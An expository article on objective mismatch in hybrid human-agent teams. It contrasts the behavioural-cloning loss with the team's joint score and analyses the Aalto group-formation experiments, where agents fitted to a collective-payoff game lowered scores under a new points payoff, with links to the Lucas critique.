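# Why agents fitted to all-human teamwork can fail with human partners: objective mismatch in hybrid teams

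## Hybrid teams, fitted agents and two kinds of objective mismatch

A hybrid team has at least one person and at least one autonomous agent working on a shared task, such as carrying a load through a warehouse or playing a cooperative game over a network. One common way to build the agent is to record people doing the task with each other and fit a statistical model to their choices. These records are called all-human data, and the result is called a fitted agent, whose decision rule is an estimate of how the recorded people chose. The approach is appealing because people already know how to work with each other, so an agent with human habits should make an adequate teammate.

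In some experiments, mixed teams have nevertheless done worse than all-human teams. One proposed explanation is that the fitted agent's choices still serve the goal of the recorded sessions, even though the new team has a different one. Three rival explanations would apply even if the goal had not changed. A copy of a teammate may be a poor partner for that teammate, the recordings may lack situations that the mixed team encounters, and people may act differently beside an agent than beside another person.

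### From recordings to a teammate

The hybrid team in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) is a person and a wheeled robot with one arm. They hold opposite ends of a storage box and carry it around obstacles to a mark on the floor. The robot's model of joint carrying comes from an existing dataset in which 31 pairs of people moved a stretcher-like object weighing 27 kg. Given three seconds of the object's past motion and a planned route, the model predicts how a human pair would move the object over the next second. The robot takes the first step of that prediction as its target and repeats the process twenty times a second. A separate control layer, which the researchers tuned by hand, adjusts the target whenever the person pushes or pulls, so the design combines prediction with compliance rather than relying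 on imitation alone.

Most fitted agents are built in broadly the same way. Researchers record sessions between people, split the recordings into pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it, and fit a model to predict the action from the situation. The model then acts in a team with new people. A situation is whatever the model receives as input, such as positions, scores and the partner's last few moves. The pairs usually don't record what the players were trying to achieve. If the experimenters paid for speed on Monday and for care on Tuesday, the records from both days have the same format, and the model is fitted to both.

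### What the fitting minimises and what the team scores

The standard fitting method is behavioural cloning, the supervised learning of a rule that predicts what a recorded person did in each situation. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the rule gives to action a in situation s. With N recorded pairs, the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the quantity to minimise as

L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ | sₖ).

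A rule that gave probability 0.8 to the action the person took adds 0.22 to the sum (with natural logarithms), while a rule that gave it 0.1 adds 2.30. These amounts measure how unexpected each action was under the rule, and the loss is their average. For continuous actions, such as a steering speed, the usual substitute is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action.

What the team cares about is something else. The payoff is the rule that turns the outcome of the task into points or reward, and the joint score is the result of the team as a whole under the payoff in force. If R is the payoff, π the agent's rule and h the behaviour of its human partner, the expected joint score is

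J(π, h) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ) ],

where the expectation runs over the situations s₁, s₂ and so on that the two of them reach together. The best reply to h is the behaviour that makes J(π, h) as high as it can be for that partner. R appears nowhere in the cloning loss. Nor does the partner, except as part of the scenery in each recorded situation.

An agent with the lowest possible cloning loss can score worse with a human partner than an agent whose cloning loss is infinite, as an invented example shows. Two workers assemble furniture. At each step, each worker either fetches a part or fastens one without consulting the other, and the team earns a point if they do different jobs. In the recordings, people fetch 70% of the time and fasten 30% of the time. The rule with the lowest possible cloning loss, about 0.61, fetches and fastens at those same rates. Paired with a person, it earns a point with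 probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. An agent that always fastens would earn a point with probability 0.7. Always fastening is the best reply to such a partner, but its cloning loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to fetching, which the recorded people did most of the time.

Two people also earn 0.42 in this example. Replacing one of them with an exact copy does not change the score if the other person behaves as before. So the gap between predicting people and helping them can explain why a fitted agent falls short of the best available partner, but it cannot by itself make a hybrid team score lower than an all-human one. That happens only if the copy is inexact or something has changed since the recording.

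Copies are usually inexact, so the form of the loss matters again. The loss weights each error by how often the situation occurred and how surprising the person's action was, but not by how much the error lowers the score. A model that cannot fit everything will tend to fit the frequent situations and may miss the rare one on which the score depends.

### A goal that nobody programmed

A fitted agent can behave as if it had a goal, although the cloning loss contains none. If the recorded workers hurried because the experimenters paid for speed, the agent will hurry too. In *Ratatouille*, a study of robots that learn to drive among pedestrians, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) write that under behavioural cloning the task objectives are "encoded implicitly" in the demonstrated behaviour. A fitted agent's implicit objective is the goal that its choices serve, although nobody wrote that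 goal into the agent.

An agent's choices can serve a goal without the agent wanting it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "behavioral objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and a different term for an objective that the system represents internally and searches for ways to satisfy. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which can be described as serving the goal of keeping water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so. Many fitted agents are closer to the bottle cap than to a planner. A fitted formula that maps a few features of the situation to a probability of acting can have an implicit objective only in the behavioural sense.

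Even in that sense the objective may not be unique. Hubinger and colleagues proposed defining it as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. This method works backwards from behaviour to the reward that best explains it, but as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, the problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its behaviour equally well. Only a maze with blue doors can separate them. A claim that a fitted agent still serves an old goal is therefore best read as a prediction about its choices where the old and new goals call for different actions, because the claim cannot be checked where they call for the same one.

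### One phrase for two problems

"Objective mismatch" suits two different problems, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Payoff mismatch is a difference between the payoff when the data were recorded and the team's current payoff. *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game* (Takko, Monsivais and colleagues, 2021) offers this explanation for the results of agents fitted to a purely collective game and then placed among people who earned points mainly for their own group. In the furniture example, if the team now earns a point for every part fetched and nothing for fastening, people read the new instructions and fetch every time, so two of them earn 2 points a step. The clone still fetches 70% of the time, so the hybrid team earns 1.7. This time the hybrid team does worse than the all-human one even though the clone is an exact copy, and its loss on the old records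 is still 0.61, the lowest possible.

Criterion mismatch exists even when the payoff never changes, because the agent was trained to predict human actions but its users judge it by the joint score. Yang and Mavrogiannis fitted their carrying model by its error in predicting how the box would move, then judged the robot by measures such as completion time and the physical effort in the interaction.

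The term "objective mismatch" comes from work on the criterion problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where the model predicts an environment rather than a person. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for agents that learn how their environment responds to actions and then use that model to choose actions. Training sets the model's parameters to maximise Σ log p(s′|s,a), the log-likelihood of the next state given the current state and action, while the controller separately looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. Lambert and colleagues defined objective mismatch as what arises when one optimises one objective in the hope of improving a second that may be poorly correlated with it. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a small model that learns to predict video frames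 may spend its capacity on background pixels, since they fill most of the image, and neglect the small moving object that the controller needs to track.

If the model predicts a person's next action instead of the environment's next state, the first of those two optimisations becomes behavioural cloning. The fitted agent is worse off, however, because it never uses the reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the controller uses the reward in the second step to pick an action, whereas a cloned agent has no second step and takes the action it predicts.

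Other researchers quickly took up the term. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single objective for training model and controller together, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorted the growing number of remedies into a taxonomy. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied the term to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers and then train a language model to score well on it. Lambert and Calandra identified mismatches between the reward model and the language model's training, between the reward model and the final tests, and between the training and those tests. They also noted a related mismatch in ordinary language-model training, which rewards the prediction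 of single tokens (words or pieces of words), although nearly all tests score the whole output. This last case is the closest to behavioural cloning, since the text to be predicted is largely a record of what people wrote.

The two problems can make each other worse. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that criterion mismatch is often tolerable while an agent has one fixed task but becomes critical once the environment changes.

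### What can change between recording and deployment

The formula for J has three ingredients, and each of them can differ from what it was in the recorded sessions.

The more obvious kind of mismatch is in the payoff R. Experimenters may change the points table, or a firm may start to care more about avoiding breakages than about speed. Often nobody checks whether the person and the agent have the same payoff. Yang and Mavrogiannis explicitly assume that the person and the robot already share an objective, but the human pairs in their training data carried a stretcher under several different instructions.

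The situations that the team reaches can change even when the payoff stays the same. In the carrying study, the box weighs 3.75 kg instead of 27 kg, and the new route has a series of turns that the recorded pairs did not face. An agent can also create new situations by making a slightly unhuman move that leads to a position two people would rarely reach, for which the model has few or no records. *Imitation Learning* describes this weakness in unseen states as the trade-off for cloning's simplicity.

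The partner's behaviour, h, can also differ in a hybrid team. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) distinguish several ways in which mixed groups differ from human ones. Machines behave differently from people, which alters the collective result even if the people don't know machines are present and don't change their own behaviour. People treat machines differently from other people, and machines also interact with one another. Finally, people and machines influence each other indirectly. People may act differently if they merely suspect that a machine is in the group, and seeing machines interact can change how people treat each other. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) adds likely sources of friction, including unequal abilities and different rhythms of learning.

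These changes rarely happen alone. A new payoff gives people a reason to act differently, and their new behaviour leads the team into new situations. An experiment that changes the payoff and introduces agents at the same time has probably changed all three ingredients, and we can't tell from a low score alone which of them caused it.

### The comparisons that a claim of failure needs

Whether a hybrid team has failed depends on the baseline. The natural baseline is J(h, h), the performance of an all-human team of the same size on the same task under the *current* payoff. If the payoff has changed since the original recording sessions, scores from those sessions are not a valid baseline because they were calculated under a different payoff.

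The other necessary comparison is with J(π, π), the score of an all-agent team. If that score is low and the hybrid team scores between the all-agent and all-human teams, the agents may simply be weak players, and each one added lowers the team's score. If the all-agent and all-human teams both do well but the hybrid team does worse than either, the problem is in how agents and people play together. A high all-agent score does not guarantee a high hybrid score. Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, directly raises J(π, π) but may not raise J(π, h).

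Takko and colleagues ran all three kinds of team in the game discussed above, and arranged the hybrid team in two ways. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also compares mixed groups with all-human and all-agent groups. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of coordination between agents with separate roles, includes a study in which one person works alone, one person works with two agents, or three people work together. The solo condition is useful because a hybrid team can beat a badly organised human team and still do worse than one person working alone.

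None of these comparisons shows how good a partner the agent could have been. Measuring that requires the score of the best reply to those people, and nobody can compute a best reply to a living person. Researchers therefore often use a human proxy, a model of human play that stands in for real people in training or testing. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a proxy cloned from recordings of a cooking game that were kept out of the agents' training. The proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), built for the card game Hanabi, start from rules cloned from human play and are then trained further. A proxy costs less than real partners, doesn't tire and stays the same on every run. But it is also fitted to all-human play, so an agent's score with it is weak evidence of how people change when their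 teammate is a machine.

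## A group-formation game in which fitted agents lowered the score

The suggestion that fitted agents carried an old goal into a new team comes from two experiments at Aalto University in Espoo, Finland. In August 2017, 30 people played a network game for a shared score, and the researchers fitted a decision rule to their choices. In 2018, they placed agents with that rule among people who earned points differently. The hybrid teams scored lower than both all-human and all-agent teams. The lower score relative to all-agent teams is harder to explain, because the agents had the same rule and supposedly the same goal in hybrid and all-agent teams.

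### Thirty people, three colours and one shared score

*Group formation on a small-world* (Bhattacharya, Takko and colleagues, 2019) reports the 2017 session. In the game, each node of a network holds one player, and each player has one of three colours. Players of the same colour try to form one connected cluster, in which a path through players of that colour links any two of them. Because every node is occupied, players can move only by swapping places with a neighbour of another colour.

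Each round has two stages. First, each player of one colour may ask one neighbour of a different colour to swap places. Then each player who received requests may accept one of them, and those two players swap. The colours take turns asking, so each colour asks every third round. Players see the colours and cluster sizes of their immediate neighbours, the size of their own cluster and the size of the largest cluster of each colour. They cannot see the colours of players farther away, and they may not talk.

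The volunteers played nine games in four hours. Five games had 24 players, eight of each colour, and four had all 30, ten of each colour. The network was a grid that wrapped around at its edges, with three long-distance links added. The researchers tried to start each game with no two players of the same colour next to each other. They stopped a game after 21 rounds if the players had not finished.

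The payoff depended on what the researchers called average collective progress, which is the size of the largest cluster of each colour as a share of its largest possible size, averaged over the three colours. Clusters of ten, eight and six in a 30-player game give a value of 0.8. The researchers compared each game's value with the value random play would have produced, added up the results and paid everyone in movie tickets according to the total. A red player therefore gained as much from growth in the green cluster as in the red one.

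People solved all five of the smaller games, in nine rounds on average, and three of the four larger ones, in 16 rounds on average. Clusters usually grew fast at first. Swapping then slowed because players in large clusters became reluctant to move while a few others remained trapped in small ones. In one 30-player game, collective progress reached about 0.9 after eight rounds and then stalled. At round 14, an isolated red player swapped with a member of the complete green cluster. This broke up the green cluster and left the green player who had moved alone for two rounds, but the players soon rebuilt the cluster and finished the game. Breaking a complete cluster helped because the score counted all three colours and there was time left to repair the damage.

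### Eight numbers that stand in for a player

The researchers assumed that people choose by probability matching, which means picking each option about as often as one believes it to be useful instead of always picking the most promising one. Let P_ω be a player's estimate of the probability that option ω, such as a request to a particular neighbour, will benefit the game. Let P₀ be the same estimate for staying put. The probability of choosing ω is then

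p_ω = (P_ω/P₀) / (1 + Σ P_ω′/P₀),

where the sum runs over all the requests that the player could send. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave the ratio a simple form that they could fit by logistic regression:

P_ω/P₀ = exp(λ + α·sᵢ + β·sⱼ + δ·⟨s(cⱼ)⟩).

Here sᵢ is the size of the player's own cluster and sⱼ is the size of the neighbour's cluster. The last term, ⟨s(cⱼ)⟩, is the average cluster size of all the player's neighbours who have that neighbour's colour. All sizes are fractions of the largest possible cluster. The researchers estimated the coefficients by comparing how often people in a given kind of neighbourhood sent a given request with how often they sent none. They fitted a second set of coefficients to people's decisions to accept or refuse, using only cases where a player had received a single request.

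| Coefficient | Requests, 30-player games | Requests, all nine games | Acceptances, all nine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, own cluster size | −4.06 ± 0.52 | −4.68 ± 0.41 | −4.15 ± 0.45 |
| β, neighbour's cluster size | −3.80 ± 1.01 | −4.52 ± 0.84 | −4.39 ± 1.50 |
| δ, average for neighbour's colour | 2.91 ± 1.19 | 3.85 ± 0.99 | 4.76 ± 1.60 |
| λ, constant | 2.61 ± 0.43 | 2.96 ± 0.34 | 2.70 ± 0.33 |

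The negative α means that players are more cautious in larger clusters. Using the coefficients from all nine games, the odds that a player sends a given request rather than staying put are about 17 times lower in a cluster of eight out of ten than in a cluster of two. Together, the negative β and positive δ mean that players prefer neighbours who are worse placed than others of their colour nearby.

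In the paper's example of the rule, a blue player in a cluster of five has two red neighbours, one in a cluster of seven and one in a cluster of two, and a green neighbour in a cluster of four. The rule gives a probability of 0.08 to asking the red player in the large cluster, 0.22 to asking the green player, 0.53 to asking the red player in the small cluster and 0.17 to staying put. The most likely swap would move the red player in the small cluster to a node next to the larger red cluster. These probabilities follow from the coefficients for the 30-player games. The coefficients for all nine games would give 0.06, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.14.

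In this example the blue player mostly acts to benefit red. The formula has no term for what the blue cluster would gain from the swap, partly because the recorded players could not see who was around the node they were moving to. It also has no term for the payoff or the number of rounds left. A fitted agent with this rule clearly has an implicit objective in the behavioural sense. It helps other colours because the recorded people did so when their payoff rewarded it.

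### How the agents played without people

Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated 500 games with agents that used the coefficients from all nine games. About 82% of the games with 24 agents and 66% of those with 30 reached a solution within 21 rounds. Mean collective progress at the end was 0.98 and 0.95 respectively, so most of the unsolved games must have come close.

The human record of five out of five and three out of four covers too few games to compare with these rates. A team with an 82% chance of solving each game would solve five in a row 37% of the time, and a team with a 66% chance would solve at least three out of four 58% of the time. The agents may therefore have been nearly as good as the people at the old task, or clearly worse.

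The simulated agents combined a fitted formula with a rule added by hand. With the formula alone, members of large clusters asked members of other large clusters to swap more often than people did, which sometimes kept the agents from finishing. The researchers added a stability rule that forbids a request when both clusters are larger than 60% of the maximum size, which means seven or more members in a colour of ten. The rule raised the share of completed games and had only a marginal effect on average progress. It still allows small clusters to send requests to large ones. The researchers chose the rule partly because it helped the agents complete the collective game, so the old goal still had a small influence on the agents' design.

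The researchers also used the simulations to check how well people had played. When they varied α for requests, the agents did best near −5, close to the value estimated from human choices. People had apparently struck about the right balance between protecting a cluster and leaving it, at least for the payoff they had then. But agents with larger β and δ than the human estimates finished more games, so people could have made more use of the information about their neighbours.

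People varied a good deal in how readily they sent requests. When Bhattacharya and colleagues let each person have their own constant in the formula for requests, the constants had a standard deviation of 1.08. Someone one standard deviation above the average would have nearly three times the average person's odds of sending a given request. The agents that later played with people all had the same coefficients, so each copied an average player rather than any person in the session.

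Bhattacharya and colleagues had already proposed a next experiment that would use the agents in hybrid teams in which people had less collective or more selfish reasons for their choices. The difference between the two payoffs was therefore part of the plan.

### The same game under a points table

Takko's master's thesis, *Study on modelling human behavior in cooperative games* (2019), dates the hybrid session to 2018. It was probably the four-hour online game on 15 August for which Aalto University had advertised for volunteers. Thirty people took part, again in a computer lab and for movie tickets.

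The new payoff replaced collective progress with points. Takko and colleagues write that a player received 5 points when their own colour had a cluster of at least six, and 7 more when the cluster reached nine or ten. The player also received 4 points for each of the other two colours that had a cluster of nine or ten. The maximum was 5 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 20, and players lost the points if a cluster shrank below the required size.

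This payoff was more selfish than the old one. A player's own colour accounted for 12 of the 20 points, or 60%, compared with a third of the collective progress score. The other 8 points still depended on the success of the other groups. Both payoffs are highest when all three clusters are complete, which gives everyone 20 points and a collective progress of 1. However, the new payoff rewards only a few particular cluster sizes, while the old one rewarded every increase in a colour's largest cluster.

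The participants were also playing for movie tickets, which depended only partly on points. They played in series of up to three games and earned one ticket for taking part in a series and a second for scoring at least 27 points in it. Someone who scored 20 in the first game needed only 7 more for the second ticket. The researchers skipped the third game if the players had already reached 27 after two.

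The researchers also limited each game to 15 rounds, which gave each colour five chances to send requests instead of seven. Simulations they had run beforehand suggested that 15 rounds would be enough. The players started with some clusters already in place instead of scattered across the network. One game, for example, began with largest clusters of seven, four and two.

The game had four setups, each with 30 players in three colours. Setup A was all-human. Setup B was evenly mixed, with five people and five agents in each colour. In setup C, people made up one whole colour, agents made up another, and the third had five of each. Setup D was 100 simulated games with agents only.

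All 30 people first played four games of setup A. The researchers then split them into two sets of 15, filled the empty places with agents, and had one set play B and the other play C. They did not mention the agents until the end of the session, and nothing in the game showed which players were people. They wanted to see how people adapt to the agents' play without the bias that knowing about them might cause.

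| Setup | Players in each colour | Games | Requests per game | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people; 10 people; 10 people | 4 | 61 | Maximum in every game |
| B | 5 people and 5 agents in all three | 5 | 90 | Lowest average |
| C | 10 people; 5 people and 5 agents; 10 agents | 4 | 86 | Slightly above B |
| D | 10 agents; 10 agents; 10 agents | 100, simulated | 61 | Above B and C, below the maximum |

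All-human teams reached 20 points in all four games. The average scores for the other setups never reached 20 within the 15 rounds. The evenly mixed teams did worst, although Takko and colleagues call the difference between the two hybrid setups minor.

The number of games roughly indicates how large the loss was. Setup C took four games, in two series of two, so under the stopping rule the people in it had collected at least 27 of the 40 available points in each series. In setup B, one series went to a third game before everyone had enough points. The agents' human partners scored fewer points and spent some extra time playing, but apparently none of them missed out on a movie ticket as a result.

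### Restless agents and more generous people

Takko and colleagues observed that the agents sent more requests than people did, even with the stability rule in place. The resulting movement broke up clusters that were already earning points. They attribute this to the agents working towards complete clusters, whereas people could earn points by reaching six or nine. A cluster of six, for instance, earns each player of its colour 5 points but is slightly too small for the stability rule to restrain its members.

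The counts of requests per game, 90 and 86 in the hybrid setups and 61 in each of the others, exaggerate how busy the hybrid teams were. A game ended as soon as the players reached the maximum, which the all-human teams always did. Teams that fell short kept playing, and more rounds mean more requests even if nobody becomes more active.

A fairer comparison is between people and agents in the same games. People sent 591 requests in the 13 games. About 244 of these came from the four all-human games (4 × 61), which leaves about 347 for the nine hybrid games. Those nine games had roughly 794 requests in all (5 × 90 + 4 × 86), so the agents must have sent about 447. Every hybrid game had 15 people and 15 agents, and the people sent about 39 requests per game while the agents sent about 50, so the agents were indeed more active, by nearly 30%.

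The same rule produced many more requests among people than among copies of the agent, so the rule alone does not explain the high activity. In the all-agent games, 30 agents sent 61 requests per game, or about 31 for every 15 agents. One likely reason for the difference is the negative α, which makes an agent ask more often when its own cluster is small. If something breaks up clusters, the agents send more requests, which can break up further clusters. High activity may therefore have been partly a cause of the low scores and partly a result of them.

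Takko and colleagues point to a related effect on the people. When players of one colour have failed to form a large cluster, players of the other colours send them more requests, because helping them now earns points. The researchers saw agents receive this kind of help.

People also became more willing to accept swaps. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of requests a player accepted by the number the player could have accepted, separately for each cluster size. This rate had fallen steadily as clusters grew under the old payoff, but under the new one it rose again once a player's cluster had passed a size that earned points. People had understood the points table. They asked for swaps to build up their own colour and, once that was secure, accepted swaps that helped others.

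This change was already visible in the all-human games and was stronger in the hybrid ones. Takko and colleagues conclude that people adjusted to the agents by becoming less averse to risk. However, people's overall activity did not differ significantly between the setups, and the rates for some cluster sizes are noisy because those sizes were rare. In setup B, for example, few players ever had a cluster of exactly eight.

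A simpler explanation for the higher acceptance rates may also be that people used the same strategy in both setups but had more reason to accept swaps in the hybrid one. The researchers compared players with the same cluster size but did not match them on their rivals' cluster sizes. A player whose own colour is secure has more to gain from a swap when players of the other colours are still struggling, and in the hybrid games they struggled for longer.

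### Does the old goal explain the loss?

Takko and colleagues present payoff mismatch as one of several possible explanations for the lower score. They first suggest that either the people did not adapt well enough to the agents, or the agents' strategy did not suit the new payoff when playing with people. This incompatibility, they write, "can be the result of the objective for the autonomous agents differing" from that of the game. Elsewhere they attribute setup B's low score to the larger number of contacts between agents. They also suggest that the model was too simple, because people remember earlier moves and can infer things about the network beyond their immediate neighbours.

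The all-agent teams of 30 scored higher than the teams with 15 agents, which is a problem for the simplest form of the mismatch explanation. If every agent that serves the old goal lowers the team's score, 30 such agents should lower it more than 15. The result isn't very surprising, because the same ending is best under both payoffs. Thirty agents that all work towards complete clusters will collect most of the points on the way, even if points aren't part of their goal.

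The all-agent games went better than the evenly mixed ones, even though agents in them had contact only with other agents. This suggests that contact between agents does not lower the score by itself. If it does harm, the harm must depend on people also being present.

A better version of the mismatch explanation is that combining both goals in one game does the damage. A person with a cluster of nine wants to keep it, while a neighboring agent tries to rearrange the players to help one who is trapped. Takko and colleagues suggest something similar when they say the "simultaneous presence of different strategies" could harm performance. This would explain why all-human and all-agent teams both did better than mixed ones. But strategies can differ even when goals are the same. People remember who refused them two rounds ago and the agents do not, and that alone could make them work poorly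 together under any payoff.

The two hybrid setups offer only a weak test of this idea, because the difference in scores was small and different people played each setup. If trouble arises mainly between a person and an agent of different colours, setup C should have done worse than setup B. Of the 300 possible pairs of players with different colours, 200 consist of a person and an agent in setup C, compared with 150 in setup B. Yet setup C did slightly better. It had fewer pairs of agents, 50 against 75, which fits the authors' account of setup B. But it also had fewer pairs of people, by the same numbers, and one would expect those pairs to work well together.

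Takko and colleagues prefer another explanation for that difference. In Setup C, one colour was made up entirely of people, which may have given those players better control over how the game developed. The researchers recommend giving people more control in hybrid teams where the payoff is collective or only somewhat selfish.

The simplicity of the model is a good explanation for one part of the results. The all-human teams always scored the maximum, so a team of imperfect copies could at best equal them. Under the old payoff, the agents had solved only 66% of the 30-player games in 21 rounds, and now they had only 15 rounds, so it is not surprising that they did worse than the people. But the model's weakness does not explain why replacing half of these agents with better players lowered the score.

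Poor adaptation by the people could explain that. When all the players follow the same fixed rule, nobody has to adapt to anyone. In the hybrid games the agents could not adapt, so the people had to do all the adapting, within four or five games and without knowing that some of their partners were machines. They had also just spent four games adapting to each other. On this account, the old goal matters only because it made the agents' behaviour unfamiliar.

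Another possible explanation is that the hybrid teams moved around too much. The value of α that worked best in the 2017 simulations did so with partners who accepted swaps as the recorded people had. Partners in the hybrid games accepted more freely, so the same level of caution in sending requests may no longer have been enough. Bhattacharya and colleagues found some evidence against this: varying the acceptors' caution in simulations had little effect. However, those simulations used the old payoff, under which a broken cluster did less harm if the players could repair it before the end.

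The result surprised Takko and colleagues. Their simulations had led them to expect hybrid teams to reach the maximum sooner than people alone, because the agents would move more in a game in which people tend to be too careful. The idea was reasonable, and an earlier network experiment, which they cite only as background, had found that adding agents that acted partly at random improved human groups' performance. They admit that their expectation was wrong, at least for this model of the agents.

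They also predict that agents with cooperative habits might improve the overall result if the payoff were so selfish that the groups had no reason to help each other. The agents' old goal would then be an advantage, because they would do useful things that no person had a reason to do. Nobody has tested this in the Aalto game, but it illustrates that a payoff mismatch need not lower the joint score.

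### Thirteen games in one order

Setup A is the right kind of baseline for the hybrid teams because its games used the new payoff and the same pool of people. But the all-human games always came first, so participants had already played four games of about 20 minutes each before the agents joined. Tiredness may have lowered the hybrid scores, or practice may have raised them. Takko and colleagues mention tiredness only as a reason for not making the session longer.

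The 2017 session offers slight evidence against a practice effect. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no statistically significant changes in people's choices over the nine games. The closest was a difference between requests in the first five games and the last four (p = 0.07), and those two sets of games also differed in the number of players. However, that session had a different payoff and no change of partners halfway through.

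The rewards may also have lowered the score of the fifth game in setup B, because the people in one colour had already collected their 27 points and had no further ticket to win. But this can't explain the whole pattern. In the all-human setup, players needed only 7 more points after a perfect first game, yet they scored 20 again.

Takko and colleagues describe the performance of setup B as "significantly lower", but they report no significance test for the scores, only standard errors on a graph of average points. They could have run a one-sided permutation test, which would give a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008, if all four all-human games had scored higher than all five evenly mixed games. But that test assumes that the games could have come in any order, which they could not. It also treats the games as independent, although the same 15 people played all five games of setup B and another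 15 played all four of setup C, so there was in effect one hybrid team of each kind.

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) shows that this kind of experiment can produce much more evidence than the Aalto experiment did. Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and assigned them at random to 11 conditions in 230 sessions. They found that partly random agents improved the performance of human groups. This does not contradict the Aalto result, because their agents were not copies of recorded players and the task was to give neighbours different colours.

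The most important gap is that no person ever played with an agent fitted or trained to the new points payoff. Takko and colleagues did train some agents on that payoff, but used them only in preliminary simulations to decide how many rounds a game should have. According to Takko's thesis, a learning model in the style of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, helped to evaluate the design beforehand. Every agent in the hybrid games used the rule from 2017, so we cannot separate the effect of the rule's old goal from the effect of playing with a simple, fixed and unfamiliar partner.

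The four all-human games, in which people played under the new payoff, could have supplied some of the missing data. An agent fitted to those games would have had the same simple formula and lack of memory, but new coefficients. If hybrid teams with that agent had scored as low as setup B, the old goal would have been an unlikely cause of the low score. However, the recordings contain only about 244 requests, and because the players always reached the maximum, there is little evidence of what people do when a game is going badly.

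## When the payoff changes and the fitted rule does not

Suppose people behave as h_R when the payoff is R and as h_R′ when it is R′. If every recorded session used R, behavioural cloning estimates h_R. In a hybrid team that plays for R′, however, the agent should ideally play the best reply to h_R′. More sessions under R would make the estimate of h_R more precise, but neither they nor a better model would determine h_R′, because the recordings contain no actions chosen under R′.

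A rule fitted to the old payoff does no harm where the old and new payoffs favour the same action. How much an exact copy loses depends on how often the team reaches situations where the best action differs between the two payoffs, and on how many points the choice is worth there. The furniture clone fell short because it kept fastening parts when only fetching earned points. If the new payoff had been double the old one, the clone would have done as well as a person.

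Researchers can reduce the problem by recording people under several payoffs and giving the model the payoff as an input. The model can then learn how behaviour varies with the payoff, at least between the payoffs in its training data. Sessions that rewarded speed or care would still be a poor guide to how people would work if they were rewarded for silence.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the same argument about forecasting in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time relied on large statistical models whose equations described how households and firms had behaved. To predict the effect of a new tax, officials changed the tax in the model and left the other equations alone. Lucas objected that people choose their decision rules in response to policy, so a new policy changes those rules and the old equations give the wrong forecast.

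One of his cases was consumer spending. Households spend more of a rise in income if they expect the rise to last. Suppose, for illustration, that most past rises did last and that households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. A forecaster who applies that figure to a one-year tax rebate will expect a burst of spending, but a household that spreads the rebate over many years will spend only a little of it at once. The household's preferences haven't changed. It wants steady consumption, so it spends most of a lasting rise in income but little of a one-time rebate right away.

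The 90 cents is part of a behavioural rule, and the wish for steady consumption is a preference that helps explain it. Economists who accepted the critique tried to estimate preferences and constraints, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed, and then derive the rule that follows from them under the new policy.

In Lucas's terms, the coefficient α in the Aalto rule is part of a behavioural rule, not a direct measure of how much people dislike putting their cluster at risk. Its value reflects how much the players cared about their clusters, what the payoff gave for a cluster of each size, how many rounds remained to repair any damage and how readily other players accepted swaps. The 2018 experiment changed the payoff and the number of rounds, and the agents changed who people played with. Each change gave people a reason to behave as if they had a different α.

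The critique does not estimate how much a rule will change when the payoff changes, and it assumes that the preferences stay the same. Some rules may hardly change.

### A threshold that the Aalto rule cannot follow

Under the 2018 points payoff, a colour earned nothing for a largest cluster of five and 5 points per player for a cluster of six. Consider an agent that has one neighbour of another colour. That neighbour is in a cluster of three, and the average for the neighbour's colour is also three. With the coefficients that Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated from the 30-player games, the odds of sending a request rather than staying put are

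P_ω/P₀ = exp(2.61 − 4.06·sᵢ − 3.80·0.3 + 2.91·0.3) = exp(2.343 − 4.06·sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the agent's own cluster size divided by ten. The probability of a request is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. The same steps give the probability that the agent accepts a request from such a neighbour, using the acceptance coefficients from the 30-player games (2.31, −3.64, −4.53 and 5.19, in the same order). The probabilities below are arithmetic on the published coefficients, not results from either Aalto paper. The last column assumes that the players who stay behind remain connected.

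| Own cluster size | Chance of requesting | Chance of accepting | Points each player of the colour loses if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0 |

No cluster size was special under the old payoff, but under the new one 5 points depend on having at least six members. A cluster of six loses those points if one member leaves, while a cluster of seven can spare a member and a cluster of five has no points to lose. A player who wants points should therefore be more careful about leaving at six than at seven. The agent is more likely to ask to leave at six, because its chance of making a request falls smoothly as the cluster grows.

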